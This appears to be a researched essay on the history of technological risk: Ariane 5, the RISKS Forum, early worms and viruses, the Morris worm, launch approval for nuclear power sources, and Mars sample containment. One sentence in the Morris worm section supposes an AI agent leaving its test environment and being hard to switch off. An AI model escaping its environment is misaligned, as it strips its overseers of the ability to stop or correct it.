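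The space agencies set up an independent board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which finished its work in about six weeks. SIAM News' *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error* summarises the cause. The reference systems used software from the older Ariane 4, which converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 4 had never come near that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, so the number grew too large, and the software shut the unit down. The backup unit had failed in the same way a moment earlier because it ran the same program. The main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engines hard to one side.

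The programmers knew that conversions like this could overflow. They protected some variables and left others unprotected to save computing time, because they believed, correctly for Ariane 4, that the values could not get so large. The calculation served no purpose after Ariane 5 left the ground, but it kept running because it had been useful on the older rocket.

The disaster supports Parnas's point that software can work perfectly within one range and fail completely just outside it. It gives weaker support to the claim that nobody could have tested the system adequately. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) concluded that engineers could have found the fault by running the reference system with simulated data from the new rocket's path. They had left out that test, partly because the software had worked so well on Ariane 4. The board also criticised the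 assumption that software is correct until shown to be faulty, and preferred the opposite burden of proof, as Sagan and his colleagues had for Mars.

### A public record of computer failures

People in different industries could learn from each other's failures only if someone collected them. Some leaders of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists, wanted it to publicly oppose Reagan's missile defence. Others did not, so as a compromise the ACM asked Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, to run a public forum on the risks of computers. He sent out the first issue of the RISKS Forum on 1 August 1985.

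Neumann combined readers' messages with newspaper reports and added his own comments. His second issue reported an accidental chemical release that injured 135 people and involved a computer program that had not yet been set up to recognise the chemical. It also covered a failed weather buoy that left three lobstermen without warning of a fatal storm. According to the index in *RISKS-1.46* (RISKS Forum, 1986), contributors in the first six months also discussed medical software, self-copying programs and the loss of *Challenger*.

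The forum was a valuable record at a time when companies could easily hide a fault like the Therac-25's from other users. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from its collection of stories, because it does not count the systems that worked. Even well-known failures could go unrecorded. One early reader noticed that nobody had written in about a cut cable that had disrupted air traffic control near Chicago, and guessed that everyone had assumed someone else would. Another reader complained that Neumann had repeated a tabloid-style story about a jealous computer electrocuting its maker. The forum also could not make companies disclose anything.

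Neumann was still moderating it more than 40 years later. He died on 16 May 2026, and an August message on *The RISKS Forum Mailing List* said his friends and fellow researchers were looking for a way to continue his work.

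## Programs that spread by themselves, 1971 to 1990

The software in the Therac-25 and Ariane 5 failed on machines where its makers had installed it. From 1971, programmers also wrote software that moved between computers, so a fault in one copy could reach machines its author had never seen. The problem resembled biological contamination, except that people wrote the programs and could include a way to stop them.

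### From Creeper to the Xerox worms

The Arpanet, a network that the Pentagon's research agency set up in 1969, linked computers at universities and research companies. In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper to show that a running program could move across it. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how Creeper would start printing a file on one computer, stop, connect to another and continue there. Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself as well as moving. Another program, Reaper, travelled the network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out.

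John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, where more than 100 small computers shared a local network and mostly sat idle at night. They wanted to use the idle machines for large computations. They took the name "worm" from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which a program spreads through a network and nobody can kill it. A Xerox worm ran in segments, each on a different machine. A segment searched for an idle computer, sent it a request to restart and then sent it a copy of the program. The segments regularly exchanged status messages, and if one stopped sending them, the others treated it as failed and found a replacement.

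Shoch and Hupp took some precautions. A worm could not take over a computer that was running someone else's program. It also contained no code for writing to a local disk, so it could not damage files that a user had left in the drive.

One night the researchers left a small worm running, and the next morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. When someone restarted a machine, the worm spread to it and it crashed again. The researchers guessed that one copy had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that it could still spread but no longer start properly. Each crash left the worm short of a segment, so it tried to add another computer. Nobody could tell which machines still held live copies, and some were in locked rooms.

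Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop because of an "ill-formed but very real concern" about such an event. They used a separate program to send a stop command to every worm on the network. The worms stopped, leaving 100 dead machines around the building.

The emergency stop worked partly because it did not rely on the worm's own method of counting its segments, which had gone wrong, and partly because a single organisation owned the network and the machines. But nobody was watching overnight, so the stop came too late to prevent the crashes. Wiener had seen this weakness in off switches. Shoch and Hupp later wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could automatically shut down a worm that grew too large.

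The researchers found that a worm could also grow when its code was not corrupted. If the network split between a worm's two segments, each would treat the other as lost and start a replacement, leaving four segments when the network rejoined. After the researchers added more checks, their worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

### Cohen's virus experiments

A worm runs by itself, while a virus inserts a copy of itself into other programs and runs when someone uses them. On 3 November 1983, Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, thought of testing a virus for a seminar on computer security. Leonard Adleman, who supervised his research, suggested the name "virus". *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes how Cohen obtained permission, hid the virus in a new program for displaying files, and announced the program on a shared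 computer's bulletin board. He carried out each infection by hand, traced the spread, did no damage and cleaned up afterwards.

In each of five trials, the virus gained complete control of the system within an hour. It took under 30 minutes on average and under five in the fastest trial. It spread even to users who knew about the test. The virus could spread without a software bug because a program normally has all the rights of the person running it, and people ran one another's programs.

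In July 1984 Cohen tested a virus on a system whose military security model stopped secret information from reaching people with lower clearance. The virus spread from a lower security level to a higher one, which the model allowed. Blocking hostile programs therefore required a different barrier from the one that protected secrets, much as containing germs and protecting Moon rocks had required opposite air pressures in Houston.

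After the first trials, the administrators banned all further security experiments on their system, including Cohen's plan to add tracing that might have detected viruses. He negotiated for several months to run trials on other systems, but was refused. The security officer there would not read his proposals, and the administrators would not let him study old activity logs, even with sensitive details removed. Cohen called this a "fear reaction" and argued that a ban stops only people who can be trusted to obey it.

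The administrators had a stronger case than Cohen acknowledged. They were responsible for other people's work, and a program that can take over a system in five minutes leaves little time to correct a mistake. But this did not justify refusing him the logs. Where Cohen had permission to measure how people shared programs, he found that a few users accounted for most of the sharing, and that administrators tended to try new programs as soon as someone announced them. He suggested that administrators use separate accounts for everyday work, which would have slowed a virus greatly with little extra effort.

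Cohen asked the National Science Foundation in 1987 to fund work on countermeasures. *Decades after creation, viruses defy cure* (Lemos, 2003) reports that the agency told him the subject "wasn't of current interest".

### Why no program can identify every virus

An obvious defence is a checker that examines any program and says whether it is a virus. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, proved that no checker can always be right. His argument resembles Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop:

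1. Suppose that somebody has a checker that gives the right answer for every program.
2. A programmer writes a new program that contains the checker and uses it to examine the new program itself.
3. If the checker answers "virus", the new program does nothing further. It infects nothing, so it is not a virus, and the checker is wrong.
4. If the checker answers "not a virus", the new program infects another program. It is a virus, and the checker is wrong again.

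Both possible answers are wrong, so a perfect checker cannot exist. A faster computer would not help, because the argument does not depend on how long the checker takes.

The proof shows only that every checker gets at least one program wrong, which may be a program that nobody would write except to make this point. A checker can still be very useful if people accept some errors. One that rejects everything outside an approved list will stop any new virus if the list is clean, but it will also block harmless new programs. Suppose another checker catches 99% of viruses and wrongly flags 1 clean program in 1,000. On a computer with 10,000 programs, 10 of them infected, it will probably find all 10 viruses and raise about 10 false alarms, leaving the user about 20 programs to investigate instead of 10,000.

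Cohen also argued that defenders can find a way to detect any particular virus, and that attackers can write a virus to evade any particular defence. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs his proof with a later result that qualifies the first claim. Some viruses can change form so thoroughly that no checker can recognise every version without also flagging some clean programs.

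Cohen considered only isolation, in which users share nothing, to be provably safe, but isolation would remove much of the point of a network. Evans (2017) concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", and that engineers should aim for methods that usually work.

### The Morris worm

By late 1988 the Arpanet had grown into the Internet, which connected about 60,000 computers on more than 500 networks. On the evening of 2 November, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet from a computer at MIT to hide its origin. The worm spread through flaws in widely used software, easily guessed passwords, and settings that let users move between computers without a password.

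In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit wrote that Morris aimed to demonstrate how poor network security was. Tom's Hardware's *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out* cites an FBI account that he wanted to measure the size of the Internet. Morris refused to speak to Cornell's inquiry. The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus* reports that the inquiry could only speculate about his reasons and suggested that he might have had no explicit purpose. The worm contained no instructions to destroy files, which makes deliberate sabotage less likely but does not establish what he wanted.

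Morris meant the worm to use little computing time and go unnoticed. Before copying itself to a computer, it checked whether a copy was already there, and normally moved on if the computer reported one. But Morris feared that administrators would program their machines to report a copy falsely, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check whether a computer was already infected. Suppose each copy checks seven already infected computers an hour. Each copy then produces one unnecessary copy an hour, so the total doubles every hour and grows 128-fold in seven hours. Morris expected people to clear out surplus copies when they shut down their machines, but they typically shut them down only once every week or two. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, reports that a single machine could be running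 a hundred or more copies. The extra copies made computers slow down or crash.

Morris's worm had no emergency stop, although Shoch and Hupp had described one six years earlier. A stop signal would have let anyone who discovered it kill the worm, and Morris had designed the worm to be hard to kill. The one-in-seven rule that caused the overload was part of that design. When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. He also could not switch off machines that belonged to other people, and the same difficulty can arise when an AI agent leaves its test environment.

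Newspapers reported that the worm had infected about 6,000 computers. GAO, which audits for Congress, examined that figure in *Computer Security* (1989). The figure reportedly came from taking an estimate that 10% of the machines at MIT were infected and applying it to the whole Internet. The worm could infect only two kinds of computer running versions of one operating system, and MIT may have had an unusually large share of them. If the infected share elsewhere was a third of MIT's, the total was about 2,000. No one was responsible for counting infections, but a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated that the worm had infected 1,000 to 3,000 computers and cost from $100,000 to $10 million. Tom's Hardware still gives the 10% figure as a fact.

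### Repair by volunteers

By early the next morning, programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, and at MIT had captured copies of the worm and begun to take it apart. Spafford (1989), in *The Internet Worm*, reports that the Berkeley group had worked out temporary measures by 5 a.m., less than 12 hours after the worm appeared. That evening the group published fixes for the software flaws, and people at Purdue University found another simple way to stop the worm. Most sites had removed it by Friday evening, two days after its release.

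Volunteers passed on the instructions through email lists, including one that Eugene Spafford set up at Purdue, and through online discussion groups. Many administrators had disconnected their computers for protection, so they could not receive the repairs. Others learned of the worm from newspapers or television. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice and had no expert on site to choose between the repairs. Some sites were still disconnected weeks later.

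Participants at a government meeting on 8 November to review the incident credited the quick recovery almost entirely to an "old-boy" network of experts in Unix, the affected operating system. These experts knew one another and had access to the program code, so they could start work without waiting for permission. But the method depended on the right people hearing the news and on enough of the computer network still working.

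### The coordination centre, the audit and the conviction

The Pentagon's research agency responded by creating the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. GAO dates this to mid-November, while Spafford says a separate break-in on 29 November prompted it. CERT had a staff of five and more than 100 specialists on call. Its job was to coordinate emergency work and circulate information about flaws and repairs. According to GAO, it had "no authority" and could only make recommendations. Spafford complained that it was recruiting from federal agencies and the laboratories they funded, although experts in universities and industry had found the solution to the worm.

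The auditors thought the Internet needed more than this, because nobody was responsible for the whole of it. In June 1989 they recommended that the president's science adviser arrange for the agencies funding the networks to form a group to set security policy for the entire Internet. The adviser's office did not intend to follow the recommendation, and GAO closed it as not implemented.

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. In May 1990 the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, arguing that prosecutors had to prove he meant to stop other people from using their computers. The Second Circuit ruled in 1991 that they only had to prove he meant to gain access without authorization. The overload was largely a mistake, but under this ruling someone who deliberately broke into other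 people's computers could be convicted even if they had misjudged how fast their program would spread.

### Faster warnings for the same products

These responses made it easier to share information quickly. Administrators could now report attacks to CERT, and in February 1989 the Department of Energy began setting up a similar centre. But neither CERT nor the conviction required anyone to sell safer software.

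More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied repairs for the flaws it had used. Officials at one company told the auditors that a single repair might need about 12 versions for its different computers and could cost millions of dollars to distribute. Some vendors held repairs for the next edition of their software, which could take up to nine months. Customers did not always install the repairs they received. In late 1988 intruders entered a computer at the Mitre Corporation, where staff had not installed an available repair. They also broke into Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where one vendor had not yet supplied the repair. Publishing a repair shows intruders where the flaw is, so faster sharing can make unrepaired machines less safe.

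Some people blamed the sites for leaving their computers open to attack. Spafford compared this to blaming an arson victim for not building her house of fireproof metal. The comparison is a fair defense of administrators who had neither the program code nor the skill to repair it, but it works less well for the vendors, who built and sold the software.

Nobody needed approval to sell network software or release a program onto the Internet. A rule requiring permission to release a worm would probably not have stopped Morris, who hid what he was doing. Security standards for vendors might have removed some of the flaws he used, but they would also have raised costs and slowed the network's rapid growth, which one official credited to the lack of central control. Going without such standards seemed an acceptable trade in 1988, since the worm had mostly wasted computing and staff time. But experts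 told the auditors that a few changes to the program would have let it erase files, and someone who wanted to do that could have used the same flaws.

The same problems persisted for more than a decade. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU virus spread around the world by email, and Jack Brock, who had directed the 1989 audit, testified to a Senate subcommittee. He still called for better "alert and coordination capabilities" in the title of his testimony, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock, 2000). Fifteen years after the 1988 worm, Spafford wrote in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that programmers had since produced hundreds of flaws of one kind the worm had exploited, and that people were still arguing about who was responsible for security.

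## Approval before launch: nuclear power sources and Mars samples, 1964 to 2026

By 1988, US agencies had needed White House approval to launch plutonium into space for more than ten years, while anyone could release a program onto the Internet without permission. Launch approval requires officials to judge safety before the flight, while it can still be stopped. The rule grew out of worries about large experiments of every kind, and officials may one day use it to decide whether rocks from Mars can be brought to Earth.

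### From burning up to surviving re-entry

Some spacecraft carry a radioisotope generator, which turns the heat of decaying plutonium-238 into electricity. The generator has no chain reaction that could run out of control. Its plutonium is most dangerous when people inhale it as fine dust.

On 21 April 1964 a US Navy navigation satellite with about a kilogram of plutonium in its generator failed to reach orbit and fell back over the Indian Ocean. The generator burned up high in the atmosphere. Its designers had intended it to burn up in such an accident, because they expected the plutonium to spread too thinly to give anyone a harmful dose. The accident roughly tripled the amount of plutonium-238 in the environment, and scientists later found traces of it in soil around the world.

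The safety design had worked, and nobody is known to have fallen ill, although a few extra cancers among billions of people would have been impossible to detect. But because the design relied on dilution, each failed launch would expose the whole world to a little more plutonium. Engineers switched to generators designed to stay intact, with a ceramic form of plutonium that tends to break into chunks rather than dust, wrapped in tough metal and graphite.

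Two accidents tested the new approach. In May 1968 a weather satellite's rocket went off course and a safety officer blew it up. Divers recovered the generators intact from the sea off California, and the fuel flew again on a later satellite. In April 1970 Apollo 13's lunar module carried a generator back into the atmosphere. The generator sank in the Pacific, and monitoring found no release of radioactive material. With 95% confidence, two successes rule out only failure rates above 78%, so most of the evidence for the casings comes from tests on the ground.

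### Kosmos 954

The Soviet Union used small reactors to power satellites that tracked ships by radar. When a mission ended, controllers were meant to push the reactor into a higher orbit, where it would stay for centuries while its radioactivity decayed. The maneuver failed with Kosmos 954, which fell on northern Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris over a huge area. Canadian and American teams searched for months but recovered only a small fraction of the fuel.

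Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and claimed about 6 million. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object does on the ground, regardless of fault. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid 3 million dollars, about a fifth of Canada's costs, without admitting liability.

The convention let Canada claim compensation after the crash, but it gave Canada no say in the launch. In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted nonbinding principles that states should publish a safety assessment before launching a nuclear power source. Compensation is also suited only to limited accidents. If an organism from Mars did permanent damage to life on Earth, there might be no way to repair the damage and nobody able to pay for it.

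### From Kennedy's memorandum to Cassini

In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon in space, and the radiation damaged several satellites. It was also preparing to release hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, despite astronomers' objections. In April 1963 President Kennedy signed a secret memorandum requiring agencies to tell his science adviser in advance about large experiments that might have serious or lasting effects on the environment. Agencies had to report an experiment even if they were confident it was safe, as long as others might plausibly allege such effects. NASA apparently never applied the memorandum to the Moon landing.

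This rule was sensible because the people running a project are often the last to doubt it. But it was weak because the agency still had to decide whether its own project counted as such an experiment, and outsiders who did not know about the rule could not complain if the agency broke it.

President Carter replaced the memorandum in December 1977 with a directive that kept the general rule and added a separate procedure for nuclear launches. An interagency panel reviewed the safety analysis and wrote its own evaluation. The agency running the mission then had to request the president's approval through the White House science office, whose director could grant it or refer the decision to the president.

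The hardest public test of this procedure was Cassini, a probe that NASA launched to Saturn in October 1997. It carried about 33 kilograms of plutonium fuel because sunlight at Saturn is only about 1% as strong as at Earth. Critics objected to the launch and to a flyby planned for 1999, in which Cassini would use Earth's gravity to gain speed. NASA put the chance of an accidental re-entry during the flyby at less than 1 in a million. In 1995 it had estimated that such an accident would cause about 2,300 cancer deaths over 50 years, but by 1997 it had lowered the estimate to about 120. The physicist Michio Kaku argued that the toll could exceed 200,000.

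The dispute over how many people an accident would kill mattered less than it seemed. At a probability of 1 in a million, even Kaku's figure gives an expected harm of 0.2 deaths. At 1 in 100, NASA's own lower figure gives 1.2. The critics therefore needed to show that the probability was wrong, and after *Challenger* they had reason to distrust small probabilities from NASA. But the flyby estimate had better support than the shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000. Controllers planned to keep Cassini on a path that would miss Earth by thousands of kilometres until shortly before the flyby, so if the spacecraft had failed earlier, it would have flown past.

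The review panel did some of its own calculations, so it was more than a formality. It was independent of the project but not of the agencies behind it. Its coordinators came from NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Energy Department (which had supplied the generators) and the Defense Department (whose Air Force had supplied the rocket). Members of the public could comment on the environmental statement and sue, but they had no vote. The White House science adviser approved the launch on 3 October, and a federal judge in Hawaii refused to block it. Cassini passed Earth safely in August 1999, but that was likely even if the critics were right about the risk.

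### The three tiers of 2019

In August 2019, President Trump replaced the nuclear part of Carter's directive with a White House memorandum, *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New Memorandum Mean for Nuclear-Powered Space Missions?* describes the change as a restructuring of how the government regulates and approves these systems. The memorandum set guidelines for the largest dose an accident might give any member of the public. Doses are in rem, and an average American receives about 0.6 rem a year. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes 100 rem adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer.

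| Dose to any member of the public | Highest acceptable probability | Added chance of fatal cancer for that person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 to 5 rem | 1 in 100 | 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 400 |
| 5 to 25 rem | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400 to 1 in 80 |
| More than 25 rem | 1 in 100,000 | more than 1 in 80 |

Planners "should, as appropriate, seek to ensure" that a mission meets these figures, so they are guidelines and not strict limits. They apply to the dose one person might receive, regardless of how many people are exposed. An accident that gave 20 rem to one person would fall in the same row as one that gave 20 rem to each of 10,000 people. The 1964 accident spread its plutonium so widely that it probably gave nobody as much as 0.025 rem, so a similar accident today would not breach the guidelines. However, the safety report for each mission should include the number of people who might receive more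 than 5 rem.

The level of approval depends on the kind of nuclear source and the estimated risk:

| Tier | Launches covered | Who approves a government mission |
|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive sources up to 100,000 times the A2 value, a limit used in transport rules | Head of the agency running the mission |
| II | Larger sources, reactors using low-enriched uranium, and smaller sources with at least a 1-in-a-million chance of giving someone 5 to 25 rem | Head of the agency, after an interagency board's review |
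| III | Any source with at least a 1-in-a-million chance of giving someone more than 25 rem, and reactors using other fuel | The president, or the White House science director for most civilian missions |

The A2 value is the largest amount of a radioactive material that can be shipped in a package not built to survive a severe accident. For plutonium-238, 100,000 times that value is about 160 grams, so the satellite lost in 1964 would have been in Tier II. A reactor like the one on Kosmos 954, which used highly enriched uranium, would be in Tier III because that fuel could also be used in weapons.

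The thresholds for moving up a tier are much stricter than the guidelines. A mission with a 1-in-500,000 chance of giving someone more than 25 rem comfortably meets the guideline but still needs White House approval. This is a good arrangement because an estimate can be five times too low and the decision will still be made at the right level. But the agency that wants to fly the mission also prepares the estimate, and it can avoid White House review by estimating the chance at just below 1 in a million.

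The main check on that estimate is the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board, which NASA's administrator set up under the memorandum. The board looks for gaps in the analysis early enough for planners to fix them, which the Apollo reviewers rarely did. However, it is "not tasked with repeating or conducting its own analysis", and it reports to the head of the agency running the mission, who can approve a Tier II launch whatever the board finds. Under Carter's procedure, that decision would normally have gone to the White House.

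The transportation secretary licenses commercial launches in all three tiers, so a private company needs approval from someone outside the company, while NASA can approve its own Tier II missions. The secretary must consult other agencies on commercial missions in Tiers II and III, but chooses which ones, and the specialist board reviews a commercial mission only if the secretary asks.

In August 2026, the Office of Space Commerce's *U.S. Space Policies* still listed the memorandum as current policy. It may soon be applied to a demanding case. NASA (2026) plans to launch Space Reactor-1 Freedom, a reactor-powered spacecraft, in 2028, and NASA (2026) announced on 24 November that the project had passed a major review. The United States has flown only one reactor in space, in 1965. If the new reactor uses low-enriched uranium and its estimated risk stays below the Tier III threshold, NASA's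 administrator will decide whether the agency's own reactor is safe to launch.

In a national policy issued in April 2026, the White House (2026) told NASA to have a reactor for the Moon ready to launch by 2030 and the Pentagon to aim for one in orbit by 2031. It also told agencies to look for "efficiencies and early action" in safety analysis and launch approval, such as accepting one another's safety analyses. Starting the analysis early is better than rushing it at the end, and sharing analyses would save time on similar missions. But an error in a shared analysis could pass through several approvals.

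### A one-in-a-million target for Mars samples

The 2019 memorandum replaced only one paragraph of Carter's directive. The general rule on experiments that might do large-scale environmental harm remains in force, and NASA's planners have treated it as the procedure for approving the return of samples from Mars. It is far less detailed than the procedure for plutonium. In 2020, *Mars Is Coming to Earth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that experts doubted governments were ready to guarantee containment or offer "a clear approval process for return".

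For Mars samples, the closest equivalent to a dose limit is a limit on the probability of a leak. In 2012 a European Science Foundation study group recommended that the chance of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle be below 1 in a million. The limit applied to particles as small as 10 nanometres across, which is smaller than any known virus. Whetsel, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Siqueira-Batista and Gómez*, call the general principle "assured containment" and describe it as central to the plans of NASA and the European Space Agency.

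The old contamination formula failed because it required people to guess whether Mars has life. The target avoids this problem by treating every particle as potentially dangerous. But judging whether the target is strict enough still requires that guess. If there were a 1-in-100 chance that the samples contain life and a 1-in-10,000 chance that a released organism would kill everyone, meeting the target would leave an expected harm of about 0.008 deaths. If both chances were 1, it would leave about 8,000. No experiment can determine these chances before the samples arrive, and even a perfect estimate would not settle how much risk to accept.

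The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Black swans from Mars?* (2023) quotes a related criticism of the official safety case from Chester Everline, a systems engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He objected that assurances that Mars was too hostile for life rested on "a conclusion drawn from a consensus" and not on measurements. The biosafety expert Rocco Casagrande did not expect Martian life to be dangerous. He thought very unlikely catastrophes were worth examining, but only if there was some evidence that they could happen.

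Supporters of sample return often point out that meteorites from Mars have landed on Earth throughout its history without known harm. This is the best available evidence of safety, but a meteorite's journey is harsher than a spacecraft's. Most Martian rocks spend a very long time in space and all arrive unprotected, whereas a spacecraft would bring its samples back in a few years, sealed and shielded from heat. Some microbes might survive the meteorite's journey anyway. Michael Daly and colleagues found that the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* repaired radiation damage five times better when it was also cold and dry, as it would be both in space and on Mars. If microbes can survive the journey, the meteorites are stronger evidence of safety, because living organisms could already have reached Earth.

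### Seals, landing and laboratory

The 2023 plan aimed to prevent any direct or indirect contact between Mars and the outside of the returning capsule. A rocket would lift the sample tubes into orbit around Mars in a sealed, basketball-sized container. Equipment would sterilise dust on the outside of the container with ultraviolet light, and a European spacecraft would capture the container and carry it to Earth. Scott Hubbard, NASA's first Mars programme director, said in Stanford University's *'Planetary quarantine' report reviews risks of alien contamination of Earth* that engineers planned three or four levels of containment. He said scientists would treat the samples as if they were the Ebola virus until they proved safe.

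Three seals that each fail independently once in 100 missions would all fail together once in a million missions. But a hard landing that broke all three once in 10,000 missions would make a release about 100 times as likely as the one-in-a-million target allows. Engineers also can't confirm the overall figure by testing, because they would need about 3 million landings without a release to reach 95% confidence.

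NASA's Genesis sample capsule, which carried particles from the solar wind, crashed in the Utah desert in 2004 because its parachutes never opened. The designers had placed the switches that should have triggered the parachutes upside down. The design review, the verification tests and a final review by a separate team all missed the mistake. None of these apparent layers of protection included a test that would have exposed it.

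The Mars capsule would land without a parachute. Barry DiGregorio, who founded a group opposed to the mission, called the landing its most dangerous moment and objected in particular to the lack of a parachute. But there is a good safety argument for the design. A capsule built to survive hitting the ground at full speed does not need a working parachute, just as the later plutonium casings did not need a successful launch. Its safety still depends on engineers having predicted the impact correctly.

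After landing, technicians would bag the container, put it in a case, sterilise the outside and drive it in a vault to a laboratory with the highest level of biological containment. The laboratory would face the same conflict over air pressure as the Houston laboratory did. One proposed solution is to surround the samples with clean air at high pressure, put a low-pressure zone outside that, and separate the two with a double wall filled with inert gas. Any gas leaking in either direction would then enter a space that staff could monitor and filter.

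The containment would also be temporary. Once scientists judged the samples safe, NASA would lend them to other laboratories, since it did not plan to buy every large instrument that researchers wanted to use. Scientists would base that judgment on finding no life in the samples, which was weak evidence of safety for Moon samples and would be weaker for organisms whose chemistry nobody knows. NASA's record with loans is also a concern, since by 2011 borrowers had lost 517 extraterrestrial samples or had them stolen.

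### Where the missions stood in late 2026

*The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled* (Brown, 2026) reports that Congress ended support for the existing US programme in January 2026. The samples the Perseverance rover has collected since 2021 remain on Mars. An earlier estimate put the cost of returning them at about 11 billion dollars and the return date at 2040, according to *NASA’s New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed* (David, 2026). In November NASA announced another study of how to fetch the samples, which will start in January 2027 and report the following winter. *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026) attributes the earlier cancellations to cost. The danger of contamination did not stop the mission, although containment made it more expensive.

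China may therefore return the first samples from the surface of Mars. It aims to launch Tianwen-3 in 2028 and return the samples in 2031 (David, 2026, *China on track to launch Mars sample-return mission in 2028*). The American approval process doesn't apply to a Chinese mission, and no foreign reviewer can stop one. Japan has already launched a spacecraft to collect material from Mars's largest moon (Live Science, *World's first round-trip mission to Mars has launched*). Meteorite impacts may have thrown rock from Mars onto that moon, but scientists estimated the chance of bringing back a living Martian microbe from there at less than 1 in a million. The international guidelines therefore let Japan return the samples without containment, so whether a mission needs a special laboratory can depend on such an estimate.

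### A quarantine laboratory on the Moon

Frederick Moxley and Anthony Ricciardi proposed in the journal *Ambio* in 2026 that samples from Mars should go to a laboratory on the Moon before they reach Earth (SpaceQ, *Researchers propose lunar quarantine to protect Earth ecosystems*). They compare any Martian organisms to invasive species, which can upset an ecosystem without infecting anyone, and point to microbes that have adapted quickly to extreme conditions. They argue that no laboratory on Earth can guarantee containment of an unknown organism after an accident (McGill University). Their abstract recommends the Moon because it is close, isolated and apparently lifeless (reprinted in Cowing, *Protecting Earth From Extraterrestrial Contamination*, 2026).

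A laboratory on the Moon would remove the riskiest step, a high-speed landing on Earth with unsterilised samples aboard. But anyone who worked there would eventually come home, and NASA's record with Apollo suggests that it would not leave a sick astronaut on the Moon to protect the Earth. Robots could do the work instead, but with fewer instruments, and a virologist quoted in the Bulletin's article wanted an electron microscope 20 feet tall. The comparison with invasive species relies on the introductions that people noticed, and most species that arrive somewhere new fail to establish themselves. The risk is still real, but a lunar laboratory seems unlikely to be ready in time, because Congress has just cancelled a cheaper plan and the Chinese samples are due in 2031. NASA considered a quarantine station in Earth orbit in 1981 but never built it.

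### Private missions

Approval for Mars samples has so far been a matter for governments, since only they could pay for such a mission. The Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of them, but leaves states to decide what that means. Legal scholars have argued that these rules, written for a few governments, now have to cover many private operators. Each operator would bear the full cost of its precautions but share the benefit with everyone, so it has a reason to do too little. The threat of a lawsuit is also a poor deterrent, because the catastrophe might destroy the courts that would hear the case.

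Two cases have shown the gap. In February 2018 SpaceX launched its founder's car on a test flight. He had announced that the car was going to Mars, but nobody had sterilised it for Mars. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, had no process for checking whether the car met US treaty obligations. It approved the flight after establishing that the car would not reach the planet. In 2019 a private Israeli probe crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive drying out. An American nonprofit had put them aboard, and the US government learned of them only when the nonprofit announced it afterwards.

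The tardigrades almost certainly did no harm, because they cannot grow on the Moon, but the government failed to find out about them before launch. NASA knows a great deal about planetary protection but can regulate companies only through conditions in its contracts. The FAA can refuse a launch but has little of the expertise. Some company representatives argue that NASA's rules don't apply to them. Companies also have a financial reason to resist, since planetary protection may account for about 10% of the budget of the most sensitive missions.

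The question is becoming more urgent. In August 2026 the White House's *National Space Transportation Policy* (2026) told NASA to explore commercial ways of landing robots on Mars, and of sending people there and returning them to Earth. People carry trillions of microbes, and a returning crew would raise the problem of the Apollo quarantine again. In the terms of service for Starlink, its satellite internet business, SpaceX declares that "no Earth-based government has authority or sovereignty over Martian activities". A company cannot cancel its government's treaty obligations with a customer contract, but the clause suggests that SpaceX might be reluctant to accept supervision.

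The Commerce Department has proposed a new process for missions that existing licences do not clearly cover. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) describes a voluntary certificate that the department would normally grant within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagree. By November, the department had chosen four companies for a pilot, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification*. The proposal does not mention planetary protection by name, but the department could refuse a mission that was likely to make the United States break its international obligations, which include the treaty's ban on harmful contamination. A single application would also make the government more likely to learn about cargo like the tardigrades before launch.

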